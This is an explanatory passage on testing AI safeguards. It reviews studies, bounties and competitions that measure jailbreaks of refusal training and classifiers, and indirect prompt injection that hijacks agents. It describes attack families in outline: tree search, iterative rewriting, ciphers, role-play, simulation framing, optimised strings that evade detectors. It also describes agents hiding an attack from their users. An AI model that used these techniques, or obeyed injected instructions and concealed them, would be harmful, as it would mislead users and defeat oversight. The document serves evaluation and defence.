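| Protect AI | 15% → 90% | 0% → 81% | 39% |
| PIGuard | 0% → 71% | 0% → 49% | 39% |
| PromptGuard | 26% → 94% | 0% → 75% | 72% |
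| Model Armor | 28% → 90% | 0% → 56% | 59% |
| MELON | 0% → 89% | 0% → 71% | 58% |

On GPT-5 Mini, the static attack had a success rate of zero with every defence, and also with none. A developer who added any of these defences to that model and ran the fixed suite would have had a perfect result to publish, even though the defence contributed nothing to it. The adaptive attack does reveal differences between the defences, with attack success rates from 47% to 81%.

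PIGuard held up best on Gemini 2.5 Pro, but the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed fell from 74% to 39%. Nasr and colleagues doubt that such detectors would keep their advantage if developers tuned them to a tolerable number of false alarms.

The search attacker also succeeded more often when it was told how the defence works. With Llama 3.3 as the base model, this raised its success rate against MELON from 76% to 95%.

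The human arm had more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. Participants could watch the agent's actions as it processed their text, but didn't know whether a defence was present. They produced 265 successful attacks against Spotlighting, 178 against Prompt Sandwiching and 69 against MELON.

People and the search attacker both tried 29 of the same scenarios. At least one person succeeded in every scenario, while the search attacker succeeded in 69%. This comparison favours the humans, because it compares the best of many people with a single run of the search. Only three participants attempted all 29 scenarios. The best succeeded in 75%, and the other two did worse than the search. So a company that hires one or two testers can't assume they will do as well as a good automated attack, let alone a large group of people.

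### Eight defences for agents

Zhan, Fang and colleagues (2025) had already reported a similar result in *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents*, a NAACL conference paper. They tested eight defences against hijacking, including detectors, warnings in the prompt, paraphrasing of outside text and fine-tuning on attacks. The agents ran on two small open models, Vicuna-7B and Llama3-8B, and faced 100 test cases. Half were attempts to make the agent do something harmful directly, and half were attempts to steal data.

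Without any defence, ordinary injections succeeded 56% of the time on Vicuna and 9% on Llama. Most of the defences lowered these rates, at best from 56% to 12%. Zhan and colleagues then used the models' internals to optimise a string of text for each defence and added it to the injection. These adapted attacks succeeded more than half the time against every defence on both models. The defended Llama agent therefore did far worse against them than the undefended one had against ordinary injections.

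Their results also show that adapting an attack to a defence is different from making it stronger. One defence, perplexity filtering, rejects text that looks like gibberish, as optimised strings often do. Strings optimised with no defence in mind succeeded against it 24% of the time on Vicuna and 22% on Llama. When the researchers also optimised the strings to read more naturally, the rates rose to 76% and 61%. In most cases, the attack built for a particular defence worked better against it than attacks built for the others. A suite borrowed from tests of another safeguard may therefore miss the attacks that matter most, even if the suite's attacks were highly effective against that safeguard.

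### How far this carries to deployed systems

Most of these 20 tests are of research prototypes, and some techniques appear twice. Several of the defences are just a paragraph of prompt text, and several others are small classifiers. Model Armor, a commercial product, also failed, but one product is little evidence for a claim about all commercial products. Newer models alone can make a large difference. The three models in the benchmark by Jain and colleagues failed in 8% to 17% of contests, far below 90%. But those attackers had only 15 rounds, and their success rate was still rising at the end.

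The objection that attackers had unrealistic resources is stronger for some studies than for others. Zhan and colleagues gave their attackers full access to the model and the defence, which nobody outside Anthropic has for Claude. Nasr and colleagues tested whether a defence can be broken and deliberately set aside how hard it is to break. But their search attacker rarely needed all the queries it was allowed. Where it succeeded, the median number of queries before the first success was between 13 and 46 on Gemini 2.5 Pro, and between 38 and 110 on GPT-5 Mini, depending on the defence. One person could send that many in an afternoon. The attacker's more unusual advantage was seeing the detectors' confidence scores, whereas a user of a deployed product normally learns only that something was blocked.

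A deployed system can also respond to failed attempts. Anthropic can close accounts and adjust its classifiers, and auto mode stops a session after repeated blocks. None of the prototypes did anything similar. Jain and colleagues found some evidence that memory helps the defender. In one experiment, the defender failed in 57% of contests when it started afresh each round and in 31% when it remembered earlier rounds. When the researchers also rewrote the attacker's instructions to suit a continuing conversation, the rate was 15%. An attacker can avoid this memory by opening a new session, unless the provider links the sessions.

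Layered defences are harder to judge. If two checks each miss 10% of attacks, and their mistakes are independent, only 1% get past both. But an adaptive attacker doesn't choose attacks at random and needs only one that both checks miss. Zhan and colleagues searched for such attacks by optimising a single string both to control the agent and to look harmless to a detector. One detector's catch rate fell from 61% to 1% on Vicuna and 10% on Llama. Nasr and colleagues also report that combining guardrails did not stop their attacks, although their detailed figures are for one added defence at a time.

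Layered defenses should help more when an attack that passes one check tends to fail another. Attacks easily combined natural-sounding text with control of the agent. It is probably much harder to get a useful weapons answer that also looks harmless to a classifier reading the whole exchange, since the disguises that beat Anthropic's earlier classifiers also made Claude's answers worse. A person seeking help with a weapon also needs a long series of correct answers, whereas many of the AgentDojo attacks succeed if the agent sends one short email.

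Plan-then-execute systems defend against attacks by having the agent settle its sequence of actions before it reads any outside text, so the text can't add a new action. Nasr and colleagues left these systems out of their study because the attacks were bound to fail in most of the chosen scenarios. However, such an agent can't do tasks in which the next step depends on what it reads, such as following the instructions in a customer's email.

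I think these results indicate that deployed systems will also do worse against adaptive attacks than on a fixed suite, but not by how much. A low attack success rate on a fixed suite is weak evidence that a trained-model safeguard is robust, because every such safeguard these researchers attacked adaptively did much worse than its static score. A 90% attack success rate against a prototype doesn't predict the rate against Claude, whose layers of safeguards need their own adaptive tests.

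Whether the average or the maximum matters more depends on the kind of harm. If the harm is many small frauds, mostly by people who copy attacks from the internet, the average over those attacks is a reasonable guide to the damage. Nasr and colleagues accept that detectors are useful against unsophisticated attackers. But the average is of very little use when a single success could be catastrophic.

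### What fixed suites are still good for

Fixed suites are good for regression checks, which test whether an update has reopened an old vulnerability, but each attack needs several runs. Jain and colleagues replayed the inputs from 62 successful contests three times against the same model, and the attacks worked in 67% of the trials. A tester who replayed an attack only once and saw it fail might have wrongly concluded that the developer had fixed the vulnerability.

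A fixed attack suite gives every model identical inputs, which allows comparisons, but these are only fair if the attacks don't favour one of the models. When Jain and colleagues replayed saved attacks against a model other than the one they had beaten, the success rate was only 12%, and it varied with which model the attacks came from and which they were replayed on. Attacks found against GPT-5.4 worked on Gemini in 26 of 36 trials, while attacks found against Gemini worked on GPT-5.4 in 6 of 114. A suite assembled from attacks on Gemini would therefore make GPT-5.4 look very safe. Readers therefore need to know which model the testers were attacking when they wrote the suite.

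Comparing models also requires results for each kind of attack. Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 had similar overall rates in the benchmark, but in a larger test of the stored-password scenario, Opus gave the password away in 30 of 60 contests and GPT-5.4 in 6. Opus never accepted the ineligible conference paper, while Gemini accepted it in 26 of 60 contests. The overall averages would not help someone choose a model to handle credentials.

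The other advantage of a fixed suite is that it takes less compute. The 945 adaptive contests took about 26,000 model calls and, by the researchers' estimate, about 110 million tokens of text. One prewritten attack for each contest would have taken 945 calls. A high hijack rate on a fixed suite is also conclusive, although a low one is not. The fixed template hijacked the undefended Gemini 2.5 Pro agent 30% of the time, which is enough to show, without an adaptive attacker, that such an agent shouldn't be left alone with untrusted messages.

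## Testing refusals and classifiers against misuse

In a misuse test, someone plays a malicious user and tries to get forbidden help from the model. The same safeguard can look excellent in one such test and poor in another, because the testers have to make several choices before they start:

- who attacks (invited experts, anyone on the internet, or a program)
- how many hours and queries the attackers get
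- what they learn after each attempt, and what they earn for a success
- which layers of the safeguard are running
- what counts as a success, from one partly useful answer to a universal jailbreak

Anthropic has tested its Constitutional Classifiers with 10,000 generated prompts, in a private bounty, in a public challenge and, after a redesign, in further paid attacks. The results vary widely, and much of the variation comes from how the classifiers were tested.

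### Ten thousand prompts

For the automated test, Anthropic generated 10,000 jailbreak prompts about chemical weapons. Of these, 86% succeeded against Claude 3.5 Sonnet when it had only its refusal training, and 4.4% succeeded when the classifiers were also running.

The 86% figure makes refusal training look weaker than it is, because Anthropic had removed every prompt that failed against a model without that training. The bar for success was also low, since an answer counted if it covered a quarter of the topics in an unguarded model's answers and at least two distinct harmful topics.

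Anthropic got a very different figure for refusal training from another set of attacks, a random sample of the prompts people had written for its first bounty. It ran them with different layers of defense switched on. This time, an attack counted as successful only if the answer had at least half the detail of an unguarded one.

| Layers running | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| None | about 16% |
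| Refusal training | about 14% |
| Refusal training and input classifier | 2% |
| Refusal training and both classifiers | 0.5% |

Refusal training stopped about one in eight of the attacks that could have worked, and the classifiers stopped nearly all the rest. The model with refusal training alone gave passing answers to 14% of these prompts, but that doesn't mean the training blocked the other 86%, because the model with no safeguards gave passing answers to only 16%. That rate was probably low because the testers had reworded the questions so heavily that the answers no longer matched the grader's criteria.

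The 4.4% figure probably understates how often attacks succeed, because Anthropic had used the same collection of attacks to set the classifiers' thresholds. Even at that rate, about 440 prompts worked. No single disguise got answers to all ten questions, which is mildly reassuring, but the prompts were written in advance and nobody adjusted them after a failure.

### The private bounty

People could adjust their attacks in the bounty, which Anthropic ran through HackerOne, a company that connects developers with security testers. Anthropic invited 405 of the 800 applicants and counted 183 as active, meaning they sent at least 15 queries and the classifiers blocked them at least three times. Participants had two months to work on ten questions about CBRN weapons. A universal jailbreak could earn up to $15,000, and Anthropic paid $95,000 in total.

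Anthropic reports "over 3,000 hours" of testing, a cautious figure from the low end of its estimate. The central estimate is 4,720 hours, with a 90% range of 3,242 to 7,417. Anthropic based the estimate on usage logs, calibrated against testers' reports of their own hours, and warns that it may be too high.

The testers knew how the system was built but got little feedback. For most of the programme, they could submit a jailbreak, learn which of the resulting answers passed, and try once more.

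None of the 113 reports contained passing answers to all ten questions, even when an answer needed only half the detail of the unguarded model's to pass. Nine reports had more than six passing answers by that standard. When Anthropic required answers as detailed as the unguarded model's, no report had more than five, and the best tester reached six across all their reports. A company that defined success as answering most of the questions at half the detail would have had to announce several serious jailbreaks from the same evidence.

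The choice of questions mattered too. Only four reports got a passing answer to the hardest question, while more than 30 got one to the easiest. Anthropic recommends choosing questions that a real attacker would need answered.

One report seemed to contain a universal jailbreak. Anthropic found that a programming error had let through up to 128 tokens of the answer after the output classifier flagged it, and did not count the report as a classifier failure. That is fair when judging the classifiers alone, but for someone judging the finished product it was a bypass, because the attacker receives the text whatever the cause. In the later paper, Anthropic says that such bugs can work as jailbreaks and recommends testing the whole deployed system.

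Anthropic also tried to translate the bounty result into real-world risk. It imagined a weapons project as a series of steps and gave the attacker a 60% chance of a detailed answer at each, based on the best tester. If a project needs ten detailed answers in a row, the chance of getting them all is

0.6^10 ≈ 0.6%

This model assumes that success at one step doesn't make success at the next more likely. It probably does, since a jailbreak that works on one question about a weapon often works on related ones. Anthropic calls the model illustrative, and it shouldn't be used to estimate anyone's actual chances.

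### The public challenge

In February 2025, Anthropic let anyone attack a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet guarded by classifiers for a week. The prototype in the earlier bounty had refused too many ordinary requests to be usable as a product. Anthropic described the public challenge as a stress test on the way to deployment, and its classifiers were probably the later, much less strict version. Most other conditions also differed between the bounty and the public challenge.

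| | Private bounty | Public challenge |
|---|---|---|
| Harm covered | CBRN weapons | Chemical weapons |
| Questions | 10 | 8 |
| Attackers | 183 active, by invitation | 339, open to anyone |
| Time | Two months, over 3,000 hours | Seven days, about 3,700 hours |
| Feedback | Usually one retry | Automatic grader, as often as wanted |
| Top prize | $15,000 | $20,000, announced on the third day |
| Universal jailbreaks | None | One |

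The 339 participants held over 300,000 chats. Anthropic's chart shows 339 people passing the first question, so the participant count may leave out anyone who failed it.

Nobody passed all eight levels in the first five days, but four entrants, one of them a team of two, did so in the last two. If Anthropic had ended the challenge after five days, it would have had a second perfect result to publish. The team's jailbreak was universal. Anthropic called another entrant's jailbreak borderline because the attacker had to supply parts of the final answer and rework the attack for some of the other questions. The remaining two entrants got detailed answers to every question, but their methods did not meet the contest's definition of universal.

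That definition makes sense for research on general weaknesses, but an attacker with a list of eight questions would be just as satisfied with a different trick for each as with one that worked on all of them. The safeguard failed four times if separate tricks count.

The winning methods included ciphers, role-play, substituted keywords and prompt injection. All are familiar kinds of attack, and Anthropic had trained its classifiers against several of them, so the winners seem to have needed persistence and good feedback more than a new idea.

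The change from none to one may mean that the newer classifiers were weaker, since a system that refuses far fewer requests will usually miss more. But the attackers also got immediate feedback from a grader on whether an answer was good enough. Anthropic points out that a real attacker would have to follow the instructions to find out. It also left the classifiers unchanged all week, whereas in normal operation it could respond to attacks as they happened. A real attacker, though, doesn't have to stop after seven days. The two tests differ in too many ways to show how much each difference affected the results.

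### The successor's red-teaming

In May 2025, Anthropic continued its testing by inviting attackers to test an updated version of the classifiers on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with bounties of up to $25,000. It then moved the participants to Claude Opus 4 (Anthropic, 2025).

The paper on the successor compares four designs. People tested each one with eight CBRN questions. Anthropic calls an attack a high-risk vulnerability if it gets answers to more than five of the eight questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model gives. An attack has to get all eight answers to count as a universal jailbreak.

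| Design | Queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per 100,000 queries | Universal jailbreaks in the bounty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 1.9 | 4 |
| One exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 0.9 | 1 |
| Two exchange classifiers in sequence | 569,000 | 5 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Final system with a probe | 198,000 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |

Testers spent about 1,736 hours on the final system, and the only serious vulnerability took 30 hours to find. This is good evidence that the system is hard to break, but weaker evidence that it is harder to break than earlier versions. 198,000 queries would have found three or four vulnerabilities at the first design's rate, and one or two at the rate of the two middle designs. Finding one in the final system is therefore little evidence that it improves on the middle designs.

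Another drawback of counting per query is that a tester can send thousands of nearly identical prompts from a script, which adds to the number of queries without making the system any safer. Anthropic removed users whose queries the classifiers rarely blocked, since they might have been using the free access for other things, but that wouldn't remove a tester with a clumsy script, whose prompts would be blocked often.

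The rules also changed before the last two tests. Anthropic replaced four of the eight questions and gave testers the old ones to practise on, along with the grading criteria. It raised the top reward to $35,000 and paid more for universal jailbreaks and less for partial ones. The practice material and larger rewards should help attackers, but the lower pay for partial jailbreaks might have reduced the number reported, because someone with answers to six of the eight questions had less reason to submit them.

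The row for two classifiers in sequence shows most clearly how much the results depend on who attacks. The bounty produced no universal jailbreak, but a footnote in the paper reports that experts working outside the bounty found some, though they needed substantial effort and automated tools.

### How long experts need

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government body that tests models in partnership with their developers. It often reports the time its experts take to find a universal jailbreak, rather than a success rate. Defenders want to know how much work an attack requires, and this time is a closer measure of that.

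By December 2025, AISI had found universal jailbreaks for every system it had tested, and the jailbroken systems' answers were nearly as accurate as those of a similar model without safeguards. In some cases, jailbreaking had become harder. An expert needed 10 minutes to find and apply a publicly known weakness that made one leading system answer questions about biological misuse. Doing the same to another system, released six months later, took over seven hours and required a new jailbreak.

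That improvement did not extend to every kind of misuse. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025), a talk summarised by FAR.AI, reported that jailbreaks took about five hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful requests. AISI observed this kind of difference within a single model. Its explanation is that developers often build extra monitoring for only one kind of harm, and that a harm with few legitimate uses is easier to block without frustrating other users. The hours attackers spend on Anthropic's CBRN classifiers are therefore a poor guide to how long it would take to get Claude to help with fraud.

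A more capable model does not necessarily resist attacks better. AISI compared models' scores on a hard science test with their resistance in a public attack competition, and the scores accounted for only about a tenth of the variation in resistance. It found that the effort a developer put into safeguards mattered much more. A very capable model can be easier to attack if it can interpret a language or code that the classifier monitoring it cannot.

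These timings are rough because each comes from a small number of skilled people and depends partly on luck. AISI expects a novice to need far longer. For the two systems above, AISI measured whether the model complied, which doesn't establish that the answers were correct or that a beginner could have used them.

AISI's results look much worse for developers than the bounty results do, probably partly because AISI had more access. According to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*, government researchers working with Anthropic had received non-public configurations, internal security information and classifier data. Anthropic reports that, with this access, government testers developed a universal jailbreak that hid harmful exchanges from Anthropic's usual detection. Anthropic decided that patching that one attack would not be enough and restructured its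 safeguards. In February 2026, AISI's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* reported that a fully automated attack, run on accounts exempt from bans, had produced universal jailbreaks against both Anthropic's classifiers and OpenAI's input classifier for GPT-5. Both companies confirmed the result and have since taken measures against the attack.

Results also go out of date between the test and the release. The technology news site The Decoder reports that AISI needed six hours to find a universal jailbreak for the cybersecurity safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The jailbreak worked on every malicious request OpenAI had supplied, including multi-step agent tasks. OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times, but a configuration problem kept AISI from checking the final version. The six-hour figure therefore can't be applied to the version that customers received.

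AISI did not run such a test on Claude Fable 5.1 before its release. eWeek reports that Fable 5.1 shares its underlying model with Mythos 5.1, a version for vetted organisations that Anthropic did not give AISI in advance. AISI can still find weaknesses after release, but Anthropic can no longer fix them before the public gets the model.

### An automated study of Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1

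*Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026), an independent study, used programs to attack Claude models with 7,826 harmful requests in ten categories, from hate speech and fraud to malware and child safety. Franco leads the AI security lab at the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence. The first version, from June 2026, covered Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, and a revision added Fable 5.1.

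The attacks belong to four families:

- In tree search, a language model writes several versions of a request, drops the weak ones and develops the promising ones.
- In iterative refinement, a language model reads each refusal and rewrites the request to get around it.
- In persuasion, a language model reframes the request once, for example by appealing to authority, and gets no feedback.
- Fixed templates apply the same disguise to every request, such as an encoding or a standard role-play.

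An attack counted as a success only if at least four of five judge models rated the answer harmful.

| Attack family | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree search | 8.5% | 5.0% | 8.8% |
| Iterative refinement | 7.7% (part of the requests) | 4.7% (part of the requests) | Not run |
| Persuasion | 3.0% | 0.4% | 7.6% |
| Fixed templates | 0.17% | 0.04% | Not run |

Attacks that adapt to the model's responses account for a clear majority of those that still succeed against Opus 4.8 and Fable 5. Franco argues that this is because safety training has largely dealt with well-known disguises, while a rewritten request gives the model a plausible reason to help. Unlike a template, a program can invent a different reason for each request.

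Part of the difference arises because one tree search attempt includes many prompts, while one template attempt is a single prompt. Franco tried six templates on each request, so even if all 80 successes against Opus 4.8 were on different requests, templates worked on only 1.0% of requests, still far below 8.5%.

Running the attack programs for more rounds added surprisingly little. About half of the tree-search successes against Fable 5 came at the first step, before the program had refined any of its attempts. An attacker using these programs seems to gain more from writing several well-tailored versions of a request than from a long campaign. Human testers who found universal jailbreaks reported needing 27 hours on average, but they faced a different obstacle, Anthropic's separate input and output classifiers.

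The study's results are mainly about refusal training, because it did not set out to test those classifiers. Franco says the study does not model production safeguards such as output filters and monitoring, and that these would lower the success rates further. None of the 55 subcategories is specifically about CBRN weapons.

However, these results may reflect blocks by classifiers as well as the model's own refusals. Fable 5 returned an empty reply to 44% of the tree-search and persuasion attempts, compared with 9% for Opus 4.8. Franco treats these replies as the model declining to engage, but Anthropic launched Fable 5 with separate cybersecurity classifiers, and a blocked answer could also come back empty. Tree search succeeded on 11.4% of cybersecurity requests with Opus 4.8 and on only 0.6% with Fable 5, which is consistent with classifier blocking. Readers can't tell from the published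 rates whether the model refused or a classifier blocked the answer.

The empty replies are successes for the safeguard when the aim is to measure what an attacker can get out of Fable 5, but they hide a weakness when the aim is to study the model's own judgement. Among the tree-search attempts that got any reply, Franco found success rates of 10.1% for Opus 4.8, 9.7% for Fable 5 and 12.1% for Fable 5.1, so the apparent advantage of Fable 5 nearly disappears. Fable 5 keeps its advantage under persuasion, where the rates were 3.1%, 0.7% and 9.5% respectively.

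Fable 5.1 thus seems much easier to persuade than its predecessor. However, Franco used a newer attacking model for Fable 5.1, and a better attacker would raise the success rate even if the target had not changed. Franco replies that a better attacker should not make anything safer, yet success on child-safety requests under tree search fell from 10.2% to 5.5%. This suggests that the model probably did change, but not by how much. Running the newer attacker against Fable 5 would show how much of the difference comes from the model, and Franco hasn't done so. Until that test is run, good results for Fable 5 are weak evidence that Fable 5.1 can be trusted.

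### When the grader is wrong

Testers use language models to decide which attacks worked, because people can't read hundreds of thousands of answers. These models wrongly label some failed attacks as successes and some successful ones as failures.

Grading can count harmless answers as successful attacks, which makes a safeguard look worse than it is. In its first bounty, Anthropic graded answers against a list of points that unguarded models usually mention. Testers could collect points by getting very long answers, or by rephrasing a question until it was nearly innocent. Anthropic concluded that the best-scoring reports had mostly exploited the grading rather than beaten the classifiers, and that many of those answers were much less useful than an unguarded model's.

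Such a list also can't establish that an answer is correct, because it measures how closely the answer resembles what an unguarded model writes, and that model may be wrong. A jailbreak can also add errors, as the disguises Anthropic tried on Claude Opus 4 did. A judge that only checks whether the model complied would count those flawed answers as full successes.

Jailbreaks can make a model's answers worse, but misuse tests should allow less for this effect with newer models. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, tested 28 jailbreaks on five benchmarks. Claude Haiku 4.5 lost 33.1% of its performance on average, but Opus 4.6 lost only 7.7% when it could think for as long as possible. Performance fell more on tasks that need reasoning than on tasks that need factual recall. Zhu and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, advise developers not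 to rely on jailbreaks to degrade a model's answers.

Judges also disagree about what is harmful. Franco first had a quick scorer pick out likely successes, then gave all 6,840 of them to the five judges. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra Pro called 66.5% of them harmful and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash only 20.0%. The number of votes required therefore has a large effect on the result, here for tree search and persuasion together:

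| Votes required | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 1 of 5 | 10.4% | 4.5% | 9.9% |
| At least 3 of 5 | 8.7% | 3.5% | 9.4% |
| At least 4 of 5 | 5.8% | 2.7% | 8.2% |
| All 5 | 1.4% | 0.8% | 4.1% |

Fable 5 comes out best under every voting rule. Opus 4.8 looks slightly worse than Fable 5.1 if one vote is enough, but three times better if the judges must be unanimous. The voting rule also affected the study's published results. Its first version, *A red-team study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 models* (2026), used a majority of three judges and reported that tree search broke Opus 4.8 on about 11% of requests, compared with 8.5% in the revision. One of the original three judges confirmed at least 99% of what it received, so one more vote was enough for a majority.

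The judge can also miss successful attacks. About a fifth of the answers that Franco's panel confirmed as successes begin with a refusal, a warning or an educational remark, and a judge that read only the opening would have missed them. In one case the model called a request emotional abuse, declined it, and then listed the manipulation tactics as things to recognise. Franco counts this as a jailbreak because the user gets what he asked for, but that is debatable, since the same list could help a victim. Fable 5.1 did worst on psychological manipulation, with an attack success rate of 45.6%, and much of that figure may depend on how one judges such answers.

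Other misses have simpler causes. The grader in Anthropic's public challenge was a Claude model, and it refused to grade about 1% of submissions overall and 10% for one question. Disguised answers can also confuse a grader. Anthropic calculated that a repaired grader would have changed the outcome of only 0.26% of submissions, and most people submitted again. But only four entrants passed, so a few errors could have changed the headline result. Anthropic regraded the two people who had stopped one level short for this reason.

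Franco's five judges saw only what the quick scorer had flagged, so they could throw out false alarms but not recover anything the scorer had missed. The reported rates could therefore be too low, however strict the panel was.

Misses matter most when the reported success rate is small. Suppose a judge marks 100 of 10,000 attempts as successes, and a careful reader finds that 20 of them are harmless. The rate seems to fall from 1.0% to 0.8%. But if only 1% of the other 9,900 attempts succeeded, the judge missed 99, and the true rate is about 1.8%. To find these misses, testers also have to read a random sample of the supposed failures in full.

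## Testing agents against hijacking

In a hijacking test, the tester plays an outsider who controls a web page, an email or a file that the agent will read. A list of forbidden questions is no use here, because a hijacked agent often does something that would be proper if the user had asked for it, such as approving a code change.

### What an agent test has to include

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical scenario. A user asks an email assistant whether anything is urgent. One message in the inbox is an advertisement that contains the attacker's instructions. If the attack works, the assistant marks a message about a contract deadline as read and leaves it out of the summary, so the user misses the deadline.

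Testers should give the agent a realistic task and record whether it completes it. In the human competition that Nasr and colleagues ran, an entry passed only if the agent completed both the user's task and the attacker's. For their main results, they dropped the requirement to complete the user's task, to match the criterion for the automated attacks.

The test has to place the hostile text somewhere an outsider could reach, such as a product review, a comment in a code file or an advertisement beside a booking form. The attacker's goal should be a specific harmful action, so that a program can compare the agent's commands with the forbidden one. The result is much less open to dispute than a judge model's opinion on whether an answer sounds harmful.

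Testers also have to check what the user sees. Most people read an agent's final answer, not the record of its commands. If the answer mentions a strange instruction in an email, the user may be able to limit the damage, but otherwise they will probably accept the result.

Each type of agent needs its own test results, because attackers can reach each type through different inputs. A browser agent sees pages partly as images, while a coding agent reads files and command output.

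### The Agent Red Teaming challenge

Gray Swan, an AI security company, ran a public competition to attack AI agents from 8 March to 6 April 2025. AISI, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind were among the sponsors. According to *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), almost 2,000 people attacked 22 models in 44 scenarios for $171,800 in prizes. They made about 1.8 million attempts and got the agents to break their rules more than 62,000 times. Automated judges ruled first, and AISI's experts were available for appeals.

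The competition included both kinds of attacker. In one scenario, a user tried to talk a medical assistant into opening another patient's records. In others, participants hid instructions in outside content, such as log entries that made an agent change the permissions on a computer's files. Participants succeeded against every model and achieved every type of violation, but hiding instructions in outside content worked far more often than attacking as the user.

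| Violation | Attack by the user | Attack through outside content |
|---|---|---|
| Leaking confidential information | 7.8% | 29.8% |
| Producing prohibited content | 4.8% | 15.9% |
| Taking prohibited actions | 4.2% | 36.8% |
| All categories | 5.7% | 27.1% |

These rates are well above the 3.4% that 62,000 successes in 1.8 million attempts would give, probably because Gray Swan divided by user sessions, and one session can contain many attempts. Participants also chose their own methods, so the people who tried hidden instructions may have been more skilled. Even so, the ninefold difference for prohibited actions is large enough to matter. A developer that reports only how its agent handles malicious users leaves out the type of attack that succeeded more often in this competition.

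Gray Swan then replayed successful attacks against the other models. Attacks that had succeeded against a robust model tended to work on weaker ones too. Models from the same developer, such as Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet or GPT-4o and GPT-4.5, also shared weaknesses. If one model supervises another from the same family, the same attack may therefore work on both.

Some attacks also carried over between tasks. For one template, the attacker only had to swap in a new harmful request. That template worked in 58% of the scenarios tested on Gemini 1.5 Flash and 33% of those tested on Llama 3.3 70B.

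### The Indirect Prompt Injection Arena

Gray Swan's next agent competition, the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, left out malicious users and added a check on concealment. Over three weeks, 464 participants competed for $40,000 in prizes. They made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models, and 8,648 succeeded. Of the 41 scenarios, 18 gave the agent tools for tasks such as shopping or home automation, 15 were coding tasks, and eight involved using a computer with a mouse and keyboard. Dziemian and colleagues excluded four trial scenarios from the published rates.

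The participants were adaptive attackers, who could revise their text after seeing the agent's response to each attempt. They could read the conversation up to the point of attack and knew which action they had to make the agent take. They didn't know which model they were attacking, because the site gave the models made-up names that differed for each participant.

A program checked whether the agent had taken the harmful action. A judge model then scored the agent's final answer on criteria that always included whether it hid the attack, and the attack counted as successful only if the answer scored above 7 out of 10 on each. Seven of the 41 scenarios used only the program, so in those an attack apparently counted as successful even if the user would have noticed it.

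Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates ranging from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 (about 12,000 attempts) to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro (about 19,600 attempts). Participants succeeded against Opus 4.5 in 13 of 37 scenarios and against Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37. The comparison isn't perfectly even, because most models ran with extended reasoning off, while Gemini 2.5 Pro and two others had it on.

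The concealment rule makes these rates lower than they would be in most other tests. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts and concealed the attack in its final answer in about 53% of those cases, which gives the reported 8.5%. Opus 4.5 concealed the attack in 23.7% of such cases, so its reported 0.5% implies that it took the harmful action in roughly 2% of attempts. Learning of the attack from the final answer helps the user, but too late to stop the agent from sending money to a stranger if it has already done so.

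Across all models, attacks succeeded 4.8% of the time in the tool scenarios, 3.1% in computer use and 2.5% in coding. Opus 4.5 was instead weakest at computer use, where attacks succeeded 1.1% of the time, compared with 0.6% for tools. Attacks on Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded in 16.2% of computer-use attempts, nearly twice its rate for tools. A company choosing an agent to operate desktop software would therefore learn little from the overall average.

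Dziemian and colleagues describe their rates as an upper bound on how vulnerable the models are within a single exchange, since a real attacker usually can't see the conversation or know the names of the agent's tools. That is fair, but the rates also average in every failed attempt, including those by beginners. When the researchers replayed attacks that had already worked, at least half worked again on Claude and GPT models. An attack that has already worked on Opus 4.5 in a given situation therefore has a chance of working again that is closer to one in two than one in 200.

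The number of successful attacks also grew roughly in proportion to the number of attempts for all 13 models. Growth would have slowed if participants had been running out of ideas, so a longer competition would probably have produced more successful attacks, even on the robust models.

### Transfer from strong models to weak ones

Dziemian and colleagues chose 2,679 successful attacks and replayed them against all 13 models and two others. The results depended heavily on which model the attack had first worked on. The 44 of these attacks that had first worked on Opus 4.5 succeeded 44% to 81% of the time on every other model. Attacks that had first worked on Alibaba's Qwen3 VL never succeeded on Opus 4.5 and succeeded 1% of the time on Claude Sonnet 4.5, but 25% to 64% of the time on more vulnerable models.

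The researchers suggest that attacks on robust models exploit something basic about how language models follow instructions, while weak models also fall for simpler tricks. The pattern may be exaggerated because participants could adapt a method that worked on one model to others. But the earlier competition showed the same direction of transfer with different models, which makes the pattern more credible.

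One family of attacks presents the situation as a simulation. With very small changes, it worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. All 63 successful versions came from one participant, so a test with every other participant in the competition might still have missed the whole family.

CAISI, which helped plan the analysis, concluded that hijacking remains an obstacle to using agents securely, that models differ sharply in their resistance, and that more capable models aren't always safer. The data support the last point only weakly. Across 13 models, higher scores on a science test went with somewhat lower attack success rates, but the correlation was −0.31, which could easily be chance. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Moonshot's Kimi K2 both scored about 85% on that test, and attacks succeeded 8.5% of the time against Gemini and 4.8% against Kimi. CAISI also argues that security tests have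 to keep changing as attackers do.

Staff of CAISI, AISI, OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic helped write the paper, so CAISI's conclusions are not an independent check on it. But the involvement of several rival companies makes it less likely that the scenarios were chosen to make one of them look good.

### How a competition becomes a fixed benchmark

Competitions are expensive and take weeks, so developers want a test they can rerun on each new model. Gray Swan made a benchmark from each competition by saving successful attacks. For the Agent Red Teaming (ART) benchmark, it filtered the entries with a stricter judge and kept up to five attacks for each combination of model and scenario, which gave 4,700 attacks. For the Arena, it kept up to nine, which gave the 2,679 attacks used in the replay.

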